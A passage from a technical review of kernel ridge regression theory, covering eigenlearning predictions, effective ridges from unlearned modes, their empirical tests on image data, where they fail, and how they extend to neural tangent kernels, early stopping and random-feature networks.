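A uniform penalty is poorly suited to a target concentrated in a few directions. Wu and Xu also consider a penalty that is larger in directions where the target is weak, which gave lower error in their noise-free example than the best negative ridge. In kernel terms, weighting the penalty this way amounts to changing the eigenvalues to match the target, which removes the excess tail. This requires knowing how the target's power is distributed across directions.

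*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) studies regressions with added pure-noise features and arrives at the infinite-tail formula, but in its simulations the best ridge changes with n, as in the table above. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) finds conditions that determine the sign of the best ridge. It also concludes that the error under the best ridge falls steadily with more data, so tuning removes the double-descent peak. According to *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (2026), the standard formula for the best ridge uses only the variances of signal and noise, so it ignores the direction of the target and the particular finite sample. The leave-one-out estimate of test error avoids both problems, and its algebra also holds for negative δ, so one can use it to choose the sign of the ridge from the data.

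### Rare failures

The results so far concern the error averaged over training sets, but a method with low average error can still fail badly on a few of them. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, calculate how often this happens in linear regression with n examples and p independent features of equal variance, where p/n tends to a constant γ other than 1.

For given training inputs, the ridgeless error (averaged over the noise and a random target, and without the noise in new labels) is a constant plus

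(1/n) Σ_i 1/s_i

where the s_i are the positive eigenvalues of the inner-product matrix of the training inputs, divided by n. Normally all the s_i stay clear of zero. A single one of order 1/n is enough to add a fixed amount to the error. Zhu and Lu prove that the probability of exceeding the typical error by any fixed amount decays like

exp(−½ |1 − γ| n ln n)

An explicit ridge that grows in proportion to n limits the contribution of a tiny s_i, so a tiny s_i does no harm. A large error then requires many eigenvalues to move together, so its probability is at most of order exp(−cn²) for some constant c > 0. Choosing another exact fit does not help when p > n, because every linear method that fits all the labels has a failure probability at least about as large as the first formula gives.

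The two rates differ greatly, but both probabilities can be negligible. For γ = 2 and n = 100, the leading term of the ridgeless rate is about e^(−230), though the corrections to the exponent may be sizeable at that n. The risk of a very large error is greatest when p is close to n. For fixed n and p, the probability that the random part of the error exceeds a large value x falls like x^(−a), where a = (|p − n| + 1)/2. With 100 examples, a is 5.5 for 110 features and about 4,950 for 10,000 features. When p and n differ by at most 1, a is at most 1 and the average error is infinite, which is why the ten strong modes alone had an infinite average error at 9, 10 and 11 examples.

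All features in Zhu and Lu's model are equally strong, so it has no long tail of weak modes below a few strong ones. The result describes kernels like the short-tail example better than kernels whose unlearned modes act as a steady ridge. For the long-tail example to fail in a comparable way, the smallest eigenvalue of the tail's kernel matrix would have to drop from about 8 to nearly zero, which should be extremely rare with 100 times as many weak modes as examples. However, the theorems do not cover unequal eigenvalues, so they do not show how often ridgeless regression fails with a power-law spectrum.

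## How well do the predictions hold, and where do they fail?

Testing the eigenlearning equations on images requires the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's coefficients for those images. Until recently no formula gave these, so the first tests measured them. Canatar and colleagues computed the kernel matrix of a whole image dataset and took its eigenvalues and eigenvectors as the spectrum and the modes. With the NTK of a two-layer network, the predicted learning curves for telling 0 from 1 and 8 from 9 on MNIST matched the measured averages over 50 training sets. They repeated the test with a Gaussian kernel and a ridge of 0.01, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. With label noise of variance 0.5, the measured error rose to a peak and fell again where the formula predicted, and the peak came entirely from the variance component of the error. The predictions matched the average error from a handful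 of examples onward, although the errors for individual training sets of that size varied widely.

Simon and colleagues first tested the predictions on domains where symmetry gives the modes (a circle of evenly spaced points, the corners of a hypercube, and a sphere). They then tested them on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, estimating the eigenvalues from a large sample of images. The predicted learnabilities and test errors matched the results of kernel regression in every case.

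Both image tests take their eigenvalues from a matrix built from M images. Such a matrix has only M eigenvalues and describes a data distribution containing only those images. The error that Canatar's group predicts is an average over all M images, including the ones the model trained on. This hardly matters when n is far below M. As n approaches M, the missing tail of the spectrum makes the effective ridge too small, and at n = M the equation gives κ = 0. The tests therefore confirm that the theory can predict the error from the eigenvalues, but computing the eigenvalues took more images of the same kind than the regression used.

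### Kernels from trained image networks

In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt tested the predictions on much larger kernels. They built the kernels from the gradients of ResNets (deep convolutional networks for images), some with random weights and some pretrained on ImageNet, and used five datasets. On CIFAR-100, kernel regression with a pretrained ResNet-34 misclassified 19.9% of test images, compared with 15.9% for the same network after ordinary fine-tuning, so these kernels are accurate enough that someone might want to use them.

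One study tested generalised cross-validation, which estimates the error from only the kernel matrix and the labels, because eigenvalues estimated from samples converged too slowly to trust. Over many sample sizes and ridges, more than 90% of its predictions were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms. Their correlation with the true error was between 0.979 and 0.999 on all five datasets. An estimate based on the norm of the fitted function correlated negatively with the true error on every dataset, because the norm grew with n while the error fell. A third estimate, which used the spectrum and assumed that the target had no preferred directions, had a correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST, even though the researchers had fitted its two free constants to the true errors.

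The cross-validation estimate was nearly perfect at large ridges but slightly less accurate at small ones, which are the relevant ones for ridgeless regression. Simon's group cited this work as the evidence that their equations hold at scale. The evidence is indirect because cross-validation uses neither the eigenvalues nor the coefficients in those equations.

A second experiment tested how fast the error falls as n grows. If λ_i falls like i^(−α) and v_i² falls like i^(−1−b), the equations predict that the error of a well-tuned regression on clean labels falls like n^(−b). Wei and colleagues estimated α from the growth of trace(K_n⁻¹) with n, and b from a similar quantity that includes the labels. They then compared b with the measured rate at which the error fell.

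| Kernel and data | Estimated α | Predicted rate b | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random weights, Fashion-MNIST | 1.66 | 0.195 | 0.166 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained, Fashion-MNIST | 1.35 | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| ResNet-18, random weights, CIFAR-10 | 1.54 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained, CIFAR-10 | 1.27 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-34, random weights, CIFAR-100 | 1.48 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
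| ResNet-34, pretrained, CIFAR-100 | 1.26 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

The predicted rate is 3% to 17% too high in all six rows, but it ranks the kernels correctly. The eigenvalues alone would not, because pretraining makes them fall more slowly, which by itself suggests a harder problem. The error still falls faster because pretraining also moves the target's power into the leading modes.

### Predicting the curve from the covariance of the images

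Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, removed the need to diagonalise any kernel matrix. They guessed a formula for the modes and eigenvalues of any kernel whose value depends only on the lengths of its two inputs and their inner product. This class includes the Gaussian and Laplace kernels and the NTK of a fully connected network.

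Let the inputs have mean zero, and let s_1, s_2, … be their variances along the principal directions (the uncorrelated directions, ordered from the most variation to the least). Write z_i for the coordinate along direction i, rescaled to variance 1. On a sphere with radius r, where r² = Σ s_i, any kernel of this class is a power series in the inner product:

K(x, x') = Σ_ℓ (c_ℓ/ℓ!) (x·x')^ℓ

A mode is a choice of a degree k_i for every direction, with total degree ℓ = Σ k_i. The formula then reads

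φ(x) = h_{k_1}(z_1) h_{k_2}(z_2) ⋯

λ = c_ℓ · s_1^{k_1} s_2^{k_2} ⋯

where the h_k are the Hermite polynomials, the orthonormal polynomials for a Gaussian variable: h_0 = 1, h_1 = z, h_2 = (z² − 1)/√2 and so on. The kernel enters only through the numbers c_ℓ and the data only through the variances s_i.

The reason is easiest to see for a Gaussian kernel whose width σ is much larger than the spread of a one-dimensional input. The kernel is then close to a sum of products of the features 1, x/σ, x²/(√2σ²) and so on, each far smaller than the one before. The first mode is therefore constant, the second is linear and the third is quadratic. Because the third mode must be orthogonal to the constant, it is proportional to x² − s, where s is the mean of x². This is the second Hermite polynomial up to scale.

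The formula gives the order in which modes are learned, both within a degree and across degrees. Suppose σ = 4 and the variance is 0.5 along the first, strongest direction and 0.01 along the twentieth. Up to a common factor, the linear mode in the twentieth direction has eigenvalue 0.01, and the quadratic mode in the first has eigenvalue 0.5²/16 ≈ 0.016. The regression therefore learns the curvature along the first direction before the slope along the twentieth.

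For Gaussian inputs, Karkada's group proves the formula in two limits, one for a Gaussian kernel of growing width and one for a power series whose coefficients fall ever faster. *Learning between the peaks* also proves the formula for polynomial kernels, assuming that the effective number of input directions, (Σ s_i)²/Σ s_i², grows without limit.

The target's coefficients still have to be estimated from labelled data. Karkada and colleagues evaluated 30,000 Hermite polynomials on 80,000 images and measured how much of each polynomial the labels contain. Images are not exactly Gaussian, so the polynomials overlap slightly, and measuring each one separately would count the shared part twice. They therefore made the polynomials orthogonal one after another, from low degree to high, and treated the part of the labels that the 30,000 polynomials could not fit as noise. The same decomposition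 works for every kernel, but it requires a large labelled sample, so the method is more useful for explaining a learning curve than for avoiding the work of measuring one.

The predicted curves matched kernel regression on CIFAR-5m (five million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a small-format version of ImageNet. Some targets were single polynomials of the images, for which the group predicted how many examples bring the error down to 0.5, including constant factors. Others were real labels, such as vehicles versus animals or even versus odd house numbers. As a control, they predicted one curve with the older method, which uses the eigenvalues of a 25,000-by-25,000 kernel matrix. Its accuracy fell as n approached 25,000. A second control treated the images as equally spread in all directions and missed the curve badly.

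### The tail put back as a ridge

Every one of these predictions has to stop the list of modes somewhere, and for the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK the eigenvalues fall so slowly that the rest still matters. Karkada and colleagues handle this with the effective ridge itself. Modes far below the threshold enter the equation for κ just as a ridge does, so if the list ends after P modes, with P much larger than n, one can replace δ by

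δ + (average of K(x, x) − sum of the first P eigenvalues)

The average of K(x, x) is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so the bracket gives the tail sum without requiring any of the tail eigenvalues.

For an invented spectrum λ_i = i^(−1.1), an exponent typical of images, with n = 1,000 and only the first 30,000 modes kept, the discarded modes hold a third of the sum of the eigenvalues. Without the correction, the equation puts the threshold at 4.5 times λ_n instead of 12.8 times, and it predicts that fitting the noise adds 31% of the noise variance to the test error instead of 10%. Adding the discarded eigenvalues to the ridge restores both numbers almost exactly. The explicit ridge in the group's experiments was only 0.001, so wherever the discarded modes matter, these curves test whether unlearned modes act as a ridge on real images, at sample sizes where those modes can't be measured individually.

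### When the Hermite formula breaks

Karkada's group also went looking for failures, and found three causes.

The first failure occurs when the kernel is too narrow for the data. The eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel on one-dimensional Gaussian inputs are known exactly, so the formula's error is easy to compute. When the kernel is ten times as wide as the spread of the inputs, each eigenvalue is 0.0098 times the one before, and the formula gives 0.01. When the kernel width equals the spread, the true ratio is 0.38, but the formula gives 1, which would mean the eigenvalues never decrease.

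The second cause affects kernels with a kink at x = x', such as the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK. The formula uses only the kernel's values on one sphere, so the inputs must have nearly equal lengths. They do when they vary in many directions. The group found that about 20 effective directions are enough for the Laplace kernel, but raw CIFAR-5m has only about 9. For these kernels they therefore scaled every image to the same length and evened out the variances somewhat. Without the rescaling, the predictions no longer agreed with experiment for real labels. The successes with the Laplace kernel and the NTK come from images treated this way. For the Gaussian kernel, which has no kink, the predictions worked well with about 7 directions.

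The kink also makes the coefficients c_ℓ of the Laplace kernel grow so fast that the predicted eigenvalues eventually rise with the degree, and their sum is infinite. Cutting the list of eigenvalues at a degree between 5 and 10 still gives good predictions. Because the predicted sum is infinite, the tail has to be computed from the true average of K(x, x), as in the correction above.

The third cause is data that is far from Gaussian. Agreement worsened from CIFAR-10 to SVHN to MNIST and was poorest on a table of mushroom features, though the predicted trend was still roughly visible there. The predictions are less accurate on simple datasets than on complicated ones, and there is not yet a precise definition of how close to Gaussian the data must be.

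On MNIST, the eigenlearning equations predict the error well from measured eigenvalues, but the Hermite formula gives the wrong eigenvalues. The formula assumes that the inputs are Gaussian, while the eigenlearning equations assume that the modes are Gaussian.

### Why modes that are not Gaussian behave as if they were

Gaussian universality is the assumption that the test error stays the same if the values of the modes at the training inputs are replaced by independent Gaussian variables. No real kernel has modes that are actually independent and Gaussian. On the circle, for example, the value of cos θ determines the value of cos 2θ. Orthonormality makes the modes uncorrelated but does not rule out other kinds of dependence. Karkada and colleagues note that no realistic kernel regression meets the conditions under which the test error formula becomes exact.

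However, the derivation needs much less than the full premise. It uses the assumption only to replace u_iᵀA_i⁻¹u_i with the trace of A_i⁻¹ in the equation for κ, where u_i holds the values of mode i at the training inputs and A_i is the kernel matrix of the other modes. This replacement works if the quadratic form averages over many examples, which happens when each mode spreads its values over many inputs and has no special relation to A_i. Dependence between two particular modes hardly affects a sum over thousands of modes.

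An invented example shows what happens when the averaging fails. Suppose that the inputs are M equally likely items, and the kernel is 1 if two items are the same and 0 otherwise. This kernel is a look-up table. Ridgeless regression predicts the average label of an item it has seen, and 0 for any other. The M modes have equal eigenvalues, so the eigenlearning equations give the double-descent curve with its divergence at n = M. The exact error follows from counting how often each item turns up. For a target with mean square 1, noise variance 0.25 and a large M:

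| n/M | Eigenlearning prediction | Exact test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 1 | diverges | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The formula fails for this kernel, and it is furthest off where it predicts a divergence. Each mode is zero except on one item, so the quadratic form depends on only the one or two examples that hit that item. Nothing actually diverges, because the noise on one item never affects another.

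Conditions on single modes cannot exclude this case, so a useful condition has to cover combinations of modes. If M is a power of two, the equal eigenvalues allow the same kernel to be written with different modes that take only the values +1 and −1, and each looks as well behaved as a single mode can.

### What has a proof

Wei and colleagues prove their result from a weak version of the assumption. They require only that the trace and learnability formulas hold approximately for the given kernel matrix, which is known to be true when the features are linear combinations of independent variables. The proof first shows that cross-validation agrees with the eigenlearning formula, with an error of about n^(−1/2) (1 + δ^(−3/2)) when the eigenvalues sum to at most 1. For any fixed ridge δ, this error is small when n is large. The proof then shows that the formula agrees with the actual test error,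 but with an error bound of about √n/δ. This bound is informative only when the explicit ridge is well above √n, far from the regime in which the unlearned modes provide the regularisation.

In *Dimension free ridge regression* (2022), Cheng and Montanari bound the ratio between the true error and the formula for linear ridge regression, allowing infinitely many features. Because the bound is on the ratio, it remains useful when the error is close to zero. The features, rescaled to equal variance, must be independent or have a concentration property that Gaussian variables also have. Kernel modes can be treated as these features, but on real inputs they are not independent, and the concentration property is hard to establish.

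*A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, by Misiakiewicz and Saeed, treats kernels directly. It gives the eigenlearning formula in other symbols, with explicit error bounds at finite n. Instead of independence, it assumes hypercontractivity, a limit on how far high moments of a function may exceed its second moment. The average fourth power is 3 for a Gaussian variable with variance 1, and 15 for the second Hermite polynomial scaled to the same variance. Polynomials of Gaussian variables have such a limit at every fixed degree, but it grows without bound as the degree rises. The look-up table violates hypercontractivity because its modes have an average fourth power of M.

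Zhou and colleagues accept that the condition holds for kernels on the hypercube and the sphere, and where the modes are polynomials of Gaussian inputs, but argue that nobody has verified it for many common kernels. They say that even on the sphere, one can check the assumptions only for the roughest class of targets, those with a finite mean square and no further smoothness.

Some theorems use only the eigenvalues, so they also cover kernels whose modes contain exponentials or Laguerre polynomials, but they give only the order of magnitude of the error, and only for a growing explicit ridge. Proofs therefore exist for the exact constants on a few symmetric domains and for the rates on a wider class of kernels, but neither covers the image experiments.

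### Two examples that decide the error

Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart (2022), in *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression*, found a natural problem in which the formula wrongly predicts how fast the test error falls as the training set grows. The inputs lie on a line, and the label is the sign of x. The density of inputs near the class boundary at x = 0 is proportional to |x|^χ, so a larger χ leaves fewer inputs there. The regression uses the Laplace kernel with no ridge and no label noise.

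About n·x^(1+χ) examples lie within a distance x of the boundary, so the nearest one on each side is about n^(−1/(1+χ)) away. Between these two examples, the model's prediction is close to a straight line from −1 to +1, and its error is of order one. About 1/n of inputs fall in this gap, and the prediction is nearly exact everywhere else, so the true error falls like 1/n whatever χ is.

To get the eigenlearning prediction, Tomasini's group solved for the kernel's modes, which obey the Schrödinger equation with the density of inputs in place of energy minus potential. The eigenvalues fall like i^(−2), and the power of the target beyond mode n falls like n^(−1−χ/(χ+2)). For χ = 1, the eigenlearning formula therefore predicts a test error that falls like n^(−4/3), faster than the true error. The group also evaluated the full formula, using modes up to rank 51,000, and compared it with simulations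 on 200 training sets at each setting. The predicted and simulated errors agreed at large ridges but approached different values as the ridge went to zero.

The modes break the Gaussian assumption badly here. Near the boundary they all grow in proportion to |x|^(−χ/4), so they are large at the same few inputs, which also determine the error. The prediction there depends on only two training examples, so it keeps varying between training sets even as n grows, and the average over training sets is a poor guide to the result from any one of them.

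The formula agrees with simulation when the explicit ridge is above about n^(−1/(1+χ)) and fails below it. This threshold is of the same order as the distance from the boundary to its nearest example. The Laplace kernel's squared error bar at a point grows in proportion to the distance to the nearest example, and the implicit part of the effective ridge is, on average, such a squared error bar. The ridge supplied by the unlearned modes is therefore much larger near the boundary than elsewhere, but the formula uses a single value, κ, for the whole line. An explicit ridge above the largest local value makes this variation negligible.

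The typical squared error bar in d dimensions is of order n^(−1/d), and the one at the boundary is of order n^(−1/(d+χ)). Tomasini and colleagues find that the error falls like n^(−(1+χ)/(d+χ)), using scaling arguments that they checked in simulations with d = 2. The table compares this rate with the formula's prediction. Its last column shows the ratio of the ridge at the boundary to the typical ridge for a million examples, leaving out constants.

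| d | χ | True exponent | Predicted exponent | Ridge at the boundary / typical ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.182 | 0.183 | 1.1 |
| 35 | 1.5 | 0.0685 | 0.0686 | 1.02 |

The failure shrinks quickly as the dimension grows. With χ = 0 the predicted exponent is right in every dimension. The last row describes CIFAR-10 with its ten classes merged into two. The group fitted the measured dependence of the error on the ridge well with d = 35 and χ = 1.5. At tiny ridges, two regressions trained on different images kept disagreeing near the class boundary. Their disagreement only halved when n grew a hundredfold, and the model predicts no decline. So the assumption behind the formula fails on these photographs too, but this hardly changes the predicted rate.

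The estimate of test error from training data breaks down at the same crossover because it replaces every diagonal entry of (K_n + δI)⁻¹ with their average. Examples near the boundary are isolated, so their entries are smaller than average, and the estimate understates their left-out errors, which are large. Plain leave-one-out avoids this by dividing by each example's own entry.

### Noise that never averages out in a fixed dimension

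Rakhlin and Zhai proved in 2018 that ridgeless regression with the Laplace kernel on noisy labels cannot reach the lowest possible error if the input dimension stays fixed. This holds for any kernel width, even one chosen after looking at the data. It happens because each prediction depends mainly on the few nearest examples, and that number does not grow with n, so their noise never averages out.

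This result agrees with the formula, which classes the Laplace kernel as tempered in every fixed dimension. The theorem refutes a loose reading of the effective ridge, that a kernel with infinitely many unlearned modes can fit noise without hurting its predictions. The ridge from those modes shrinks as n grows, and in a fixed dimension it shrinks too fast to make the noise harmless.

### Kernels with fewer modes than examples

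For a kernel with M modes and more than M examples, κ is 0 at zero ridge, so the explanation by unlearned modes has nothing to say. Such kernels are common. Retraining only the last layer of a pretrained network is one example, as Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Test Error of Finite-Rank Kernel Ridge Regression*, point out. They prove upper and lower bounds that meet as n grows, assuming that extreme values of the modes are about as rare as a Gaussian's. At zero ridge the error, without the noise in new labels, approaches

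P_S + ε² M/n

where P_S is the mean square of the part of the target that the kernel cannot represent. The eigenlearning equations give (n P_S + ε² M)/(n − M), which has the same leading terms.

The formula is wrong at the next order because it treats the part of the target that the kernel cannot represent as independent noise. That part depends on the input, and Cheng and colleagues call it input-dependent noise. For a single Gaussian input x, the kernel x·x' and the noise-free target (x² − 1)/√2, the best line has slope zero, and the fitted slope scatters around zero. Independent noise of the same size would add 1/n to the error, but the true addition is about 5/n because the target is largest at the extreme inputs, which have the most leverage on the slope. At n = 1,000 the addition is 0.005 instead of 0.001, on top of an unavoidable error of 1. With M independent Gaussian inputs and a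 target that depends on one of them in the same way, the addition is (M + 4)/n against a predicted M/n, so with 100 inputs the formula understates it by about 4%.

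## How much of this carries over to trained neural networks?

A trained network makes the same predictions as ridgeless regression with its neural tangent kernel (NTK) only in a limit, and only after you subtract its random initial output. For a fully connected network, Canatar and colleagues require Gaussian initial weights, hidden layers whose width goes to infinity while the number of examples stays fixed, and gradient descent on the squared loss to zero training error.

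They give no condition on the learning rate, but one follows from the constant kernel. Let r be the column of training residuals. A step of size η on the loss ½ Σ r_j² changes r to (I − ηK_n) r. Each step multiplies the component of r along an eigenvector of K_n with eigenvalue μ_j by 1 − ημ_j, so every component shrinks to zero if η is below 2/μ_max, where μ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Adding up the changes in the prediction at a new input x then gives k(x) K_n⁻¹ y for any such η. Above this limit, the fixed-kernel calculation diverges, but a real network can move to weights with a different kernel and converge there. Simon and colleagues found that larger learning rates sped up training but tended to make the results match the theory less well.

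The equality fails under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, because the loss can always fall further if the outputs grow, so the weights never stop moving. A penalty on the weights' distance from their starting values changes less, since it only adds an explicit ridge.

### Networks of finite width

Simon's group trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 ReLU units and compared them with the eigenlearning equations and with exact NTK regression. All three agreed well on the circle, the hypercube, the sphere and pairs of image classes. The networks also reproduced the rise in error that begins with the first training example when the target lies in weak modes.

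The group then varied the width from infinity down to 20 units on the eight-dimensional hypercube. The predictions remained informative down to width 50, and at every width the networks learned the low-frequency modes better. These networks were narrow but not short of weights, since a network of width 50 still has about 8,000 weights and the hypercube has only 256 corners.

Canatar's group trained a network with one hidden layer of 50,000 units on a linear target with 25 input coordinates and several levels of label noise. The error of NTK regression followed the predicted curve throughout, but the network's error departed from it beyond a certain sample size n. They attribute this to finite width, because the random starting weights begin to contribute an error of their own. They call the network underparameterised at that point, but it has about 1.3 million weights, and the random-feature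 formula below shows that the departure can come long before n reaches that number.

### Depth and the NTK spectrum

The linear step on a high-dimensional sphere shows how depth flattens the NTK spectrum of a ReLU network and so raises the relative ridge, the effect that Canatar and colleagues calculated. Take unit-length inputs with inner product u and a network without bias terms. A ReLU layer turns the similarity u into

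h(u) = [√(1 − u²) + u (π − arccos u)]/π

This function is curved, so it adds higher powers of u, and every further layer applies it again. With one hidden layer the NTK is, up to scale,

1/π + u + 3u²/(2π) + …

and its coefficients add up to 2. In high dimension the coefficient of u^k is close to the eigenvalue sum for degree k. The linear functions therefore have 1, and everything above them has 2 − 1/π − 1 ≈ 0.68. With each extra layer the total grows by 1 while the linear coefficient falls slightly. The same calculation for deeper networks gives:

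| Hidden layers | Eigenvalue sum, degree 1 | Eigenvalue sum, degree 2 and above | Relative ridge for linear functions | Examples to half-learn them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.2d |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.36 | 1.42 | 1.9d |
| 3 | 0.91 | 2.03 | 2.22 | 2.7d |
| 4 | 0.87 | 2.70 | 3.10 | 3.6d |

The larger ridge protects against noise. By Canatar's condition for a peak, the error of the one-hidden-layer network rises somewhere on the linear step if label noise and higher-degree signal together exceed 2.3 times the target's linear power, while with four hidden layers the limit is 7.2 times. The larger ridge also slows learning, as the last column shows, so depth helps a kernel only if the target is noisy enough to need the ridge. The ridge is a property of the untrained network and does not depend on the labels.

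### Training time as an inverse ridge

Practitioners rarely train to zero error, and stopping early also acts as a ridge. Suppose that the kernel is constant and the loss is half the mean squared error. After training for a time τ in tiny steps at unit learning rate, the model has fitted a share 1 − exp(−μτ/n) of any label pattern with eigenvalue μ. Ridge regression fits a share μ/(μ + δ). If

δ = n/τ

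the two shares agree for very small and very large μ. In between, training fits more, but never by more than about 0.20. Simon and colleagues rely on a 2019 proof by Ali and colleagues that the two methods generalise very similarly, and they use ridge regression with δ = n/τ as a stand-in for training for a time τ.

They apply this to the "deep bootstrap", a phenomenon that Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi reported in 2020. The error of a network stopped after a given number of steps hardly depends on the size of the training set, unless the set is so small that the network has already fitted it. Putting δ = n/τ into the equation for the threshold κ gives

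1/τ ≤ κ ≤ 1/τ + (1/n) Σ_i λ_i

With enough data, κ is therefore close to 1/τ regardless of n. It cannot fall below κ_0, its value at zero ridge, which depends on n. Early in training, the threshold is determined by the training time τ, so the curves for different n coincide. Once τ is well past 1/κ_0, the threshold is determined by n, and more training has no effect.

The table shows this for a power-law spectrum with exponent 2, a target whose squared coefficients fall at the same rate, and no label noise. Simon's group used the same exponents in their illustration. The last two columns use the ratio of training to test error, which here is 1/(τκ)².

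| Training time τ | Test error, n = 1,000 | Test error, n = 10,000 | Training error / test error, n = 1,000 | Training error / test error, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 10⁵ | 0.0039 | 0.0026 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 10⁷ | 0.0025 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.37 |

1/κ_0 is about 400,000 for 1,000 examples and about 40 million for 10,000. Ten times more data lowers the test error by only 4% at τ = 1,000, but by a factor of six at τ = 10⁷, because the smaller dataset's error has reached its floor by then. The gap between training and test error opens at about the same time as the test curves separate, since both depend on κ.

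Simon's group ran two experiments. The first repeated the original observation with a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The second used NTK regression on MNIST to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and varied the ridge instead of the training time. Both sets of curves had the same shape. In the kernel experiment, the eigenlearning equations predicted the curves closely, and 1/κ_0 marked the point where each one left the common curve.

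This is strong evidence about kernels but only an analogy for the ResNet, which used a different dataset, architecture and loss, along with augmented images and a decaying learning rate. Nobody calculated κ_0 for it. The early overlap is also weak evidence for any particular theory, because every example is new to a network until it finishes its first pass through the data, so the size of the dataset cannot affect its training before then. A better test of a theory would be whether it predicts when a network's curves separate.

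### A second ridge from a finite number of features

A network of finite width whose weights barely move behaves approximately like regression on random features. The simplest version of this model draws N random functions from a Gaussian process whose covariance is the kernel K, and fits the labels with a weighted sum of them, with a ridge δ on the weights. As N grows, the model approaches kernel ridge regression. Jacot and colleagues prove that, for finite N, the prediction averaged over draws of the features is close to kernel ridge regression with a larger ridge δ_F, which solves

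δ_F = δ + (δ_F/N) Σ_j μ_j/(μ_j + δ_F)

where the μ_j are the eigenvalues of the n-by-n kernel matrix. Their proof works on a fixed training set and needs no assumption about how the data arose.

The equation becomes clearer after moving terms around:

Σ_j μ_j/(μ_j + δ_F) = N (1 − δ/δ_F)

The left side is the total learnability, which is at most N with N features, just as it is at most n with n examples. If N is smaller than n and δ is zero, the total must equal N and δ_F stays positive. If N is larger than n, the n terms can never add up to N, so δ_F goes to zero with δ. In that case δ_F is at most δN/(N − n), which is 2δ for N = 2n and about 1.11δ for N = 10n.

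Jacot's group tested the equation on 100 MNIST images of the digits 7 and 9. The averaged random-feature model had almost the same test error as kernel regression with ridge δ_F.

Atanasov and colleagues show how the two sources of ridge combine. Each multiplies the ridge by its own factor. In the notation used here, with T = Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + κ) for the total learnability,

nκ = δ · 1/(1 − T/n) · 1/(1 − T/N)

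The first factor comes from the finite sample and the second from the finite set of features. In the long-tail example with n = 100 and δ = 10, the effective ridge is 21.7 with infinitely many features and 25.1 with 200 features.

At δ = 0, κ stays positive only if one of the factors becomes infinite, which happens when T reaches the smaller of n and N. Of the two, only the smaller affects the effective ridge, so a model with more features than examples has the same effective ridge as one with infinitely many features. In overparameterised models that fit their data exactly, the effective ridge therefore comes from limited data, and limited width adds nothing to it.

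Limited width adds variance instead, because each draw of the features gives a different fit. For N > n and zero ridge, their formula for the extra test error becomes

n/(N − n) · (Σ_i (1 − L_i) v_i² + ε²)

For the long-tail example with n = 100, a target of mean square 1 in the strong modes and noise variance 0.25, this gives:

| Features N | Effective ridge | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.8 | 0.88 |
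| 100 | 10.9 | diverges |
| 200 | 10.9 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 10.9 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 10.9 | 0.29 |
| infinite | 10.9 | 0.285 |

With 200 features, the model has the right ridge but more than twice the error. Averaging the predictions of E models with independent features divides the extra variance by E.

The formula may also explain why Canatar's network departed from the kernel curve. The missing share 1 − L_i appears unsquared in the extra error but squared in the kernel's bias. For a mode that is 99% learned, that gives a factor of 0.01 in the extra error and 0.0001 in the bias. As n grows, the kernel's error falls while n/(N − n) rises, so the extra error eventually dominates. Atanasov's group stresses that this can happen well before n reaches the number of parameters, or even the width. The number of weights is only a rough guide to N for a real network, because the derivatives with respect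 to different weights are not independent features.

### Networks that change their features

The analysis above assumes that the kernel stays fixed during training. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, call this lazy learning, because the weights change little from their starting values. In practice, networks' internal representations often change to suit the labels, which researchers call feature learning.

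For some targets no fixed kernel can keep up. The reason is close to the conservation of learnability: predictions from n examples span at most n dimensions, so they capture on average at most a share n/M of M orthonormal targets. Consider inputs of 100 coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the products of three different coordinates. There are 161,700 such products. With 10,000 examples the average noise-free error over the family is at least 0.94, for every kernel chosen before the target is known. (A kernel built around one particular product would of course learn that product easily.)

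A network that can find out which coordinates matter is not bound by this count. One class of targets on which this works has the "merged staircase" property, which Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz defined. An example is

x_1 + x_1 x_2 + x_1 x_2 x_3

where each term adds one new coordinate to those already in use. Once the network has picked up x_1, the second term is easier to find, and then the third. The product x_1 x_2 x_3 alone lacks the property.

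Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared networks with regression using their own NTK on such functions. From about 1,000 examples onward, the networks' error was orders of magnitude lower. The same happened for multi-index functions, which depend on only a few directions of the input. On CIFAR-10, however, a wide ResNet and its NTK had similar errors up to about 10,000 images. The kernel description can therefore be accurate for natural images over a useful range of sample sizes, and the upper limit of that range depends on how well the NTK suits the target.

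Several theories quantify feature learning by how much a network's representations change. To test whether such measures track generalisation, Göring and colleagues trained networks on true and on shuffled labels. A convolutional network's NTK changed about as much on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, from which there is nothing to learn, as with true ones. For fully connected networks trained on staircase functions, the change differed between true and shuffled labels once there were about 3,000 training examples. Multiplying the network's output by 100 removed that difference and left the test error nearly the same. A second measure, the number of last-layer features needed to account for 95% of the learned function, did not distinguish true from shuffled labels in either setting.

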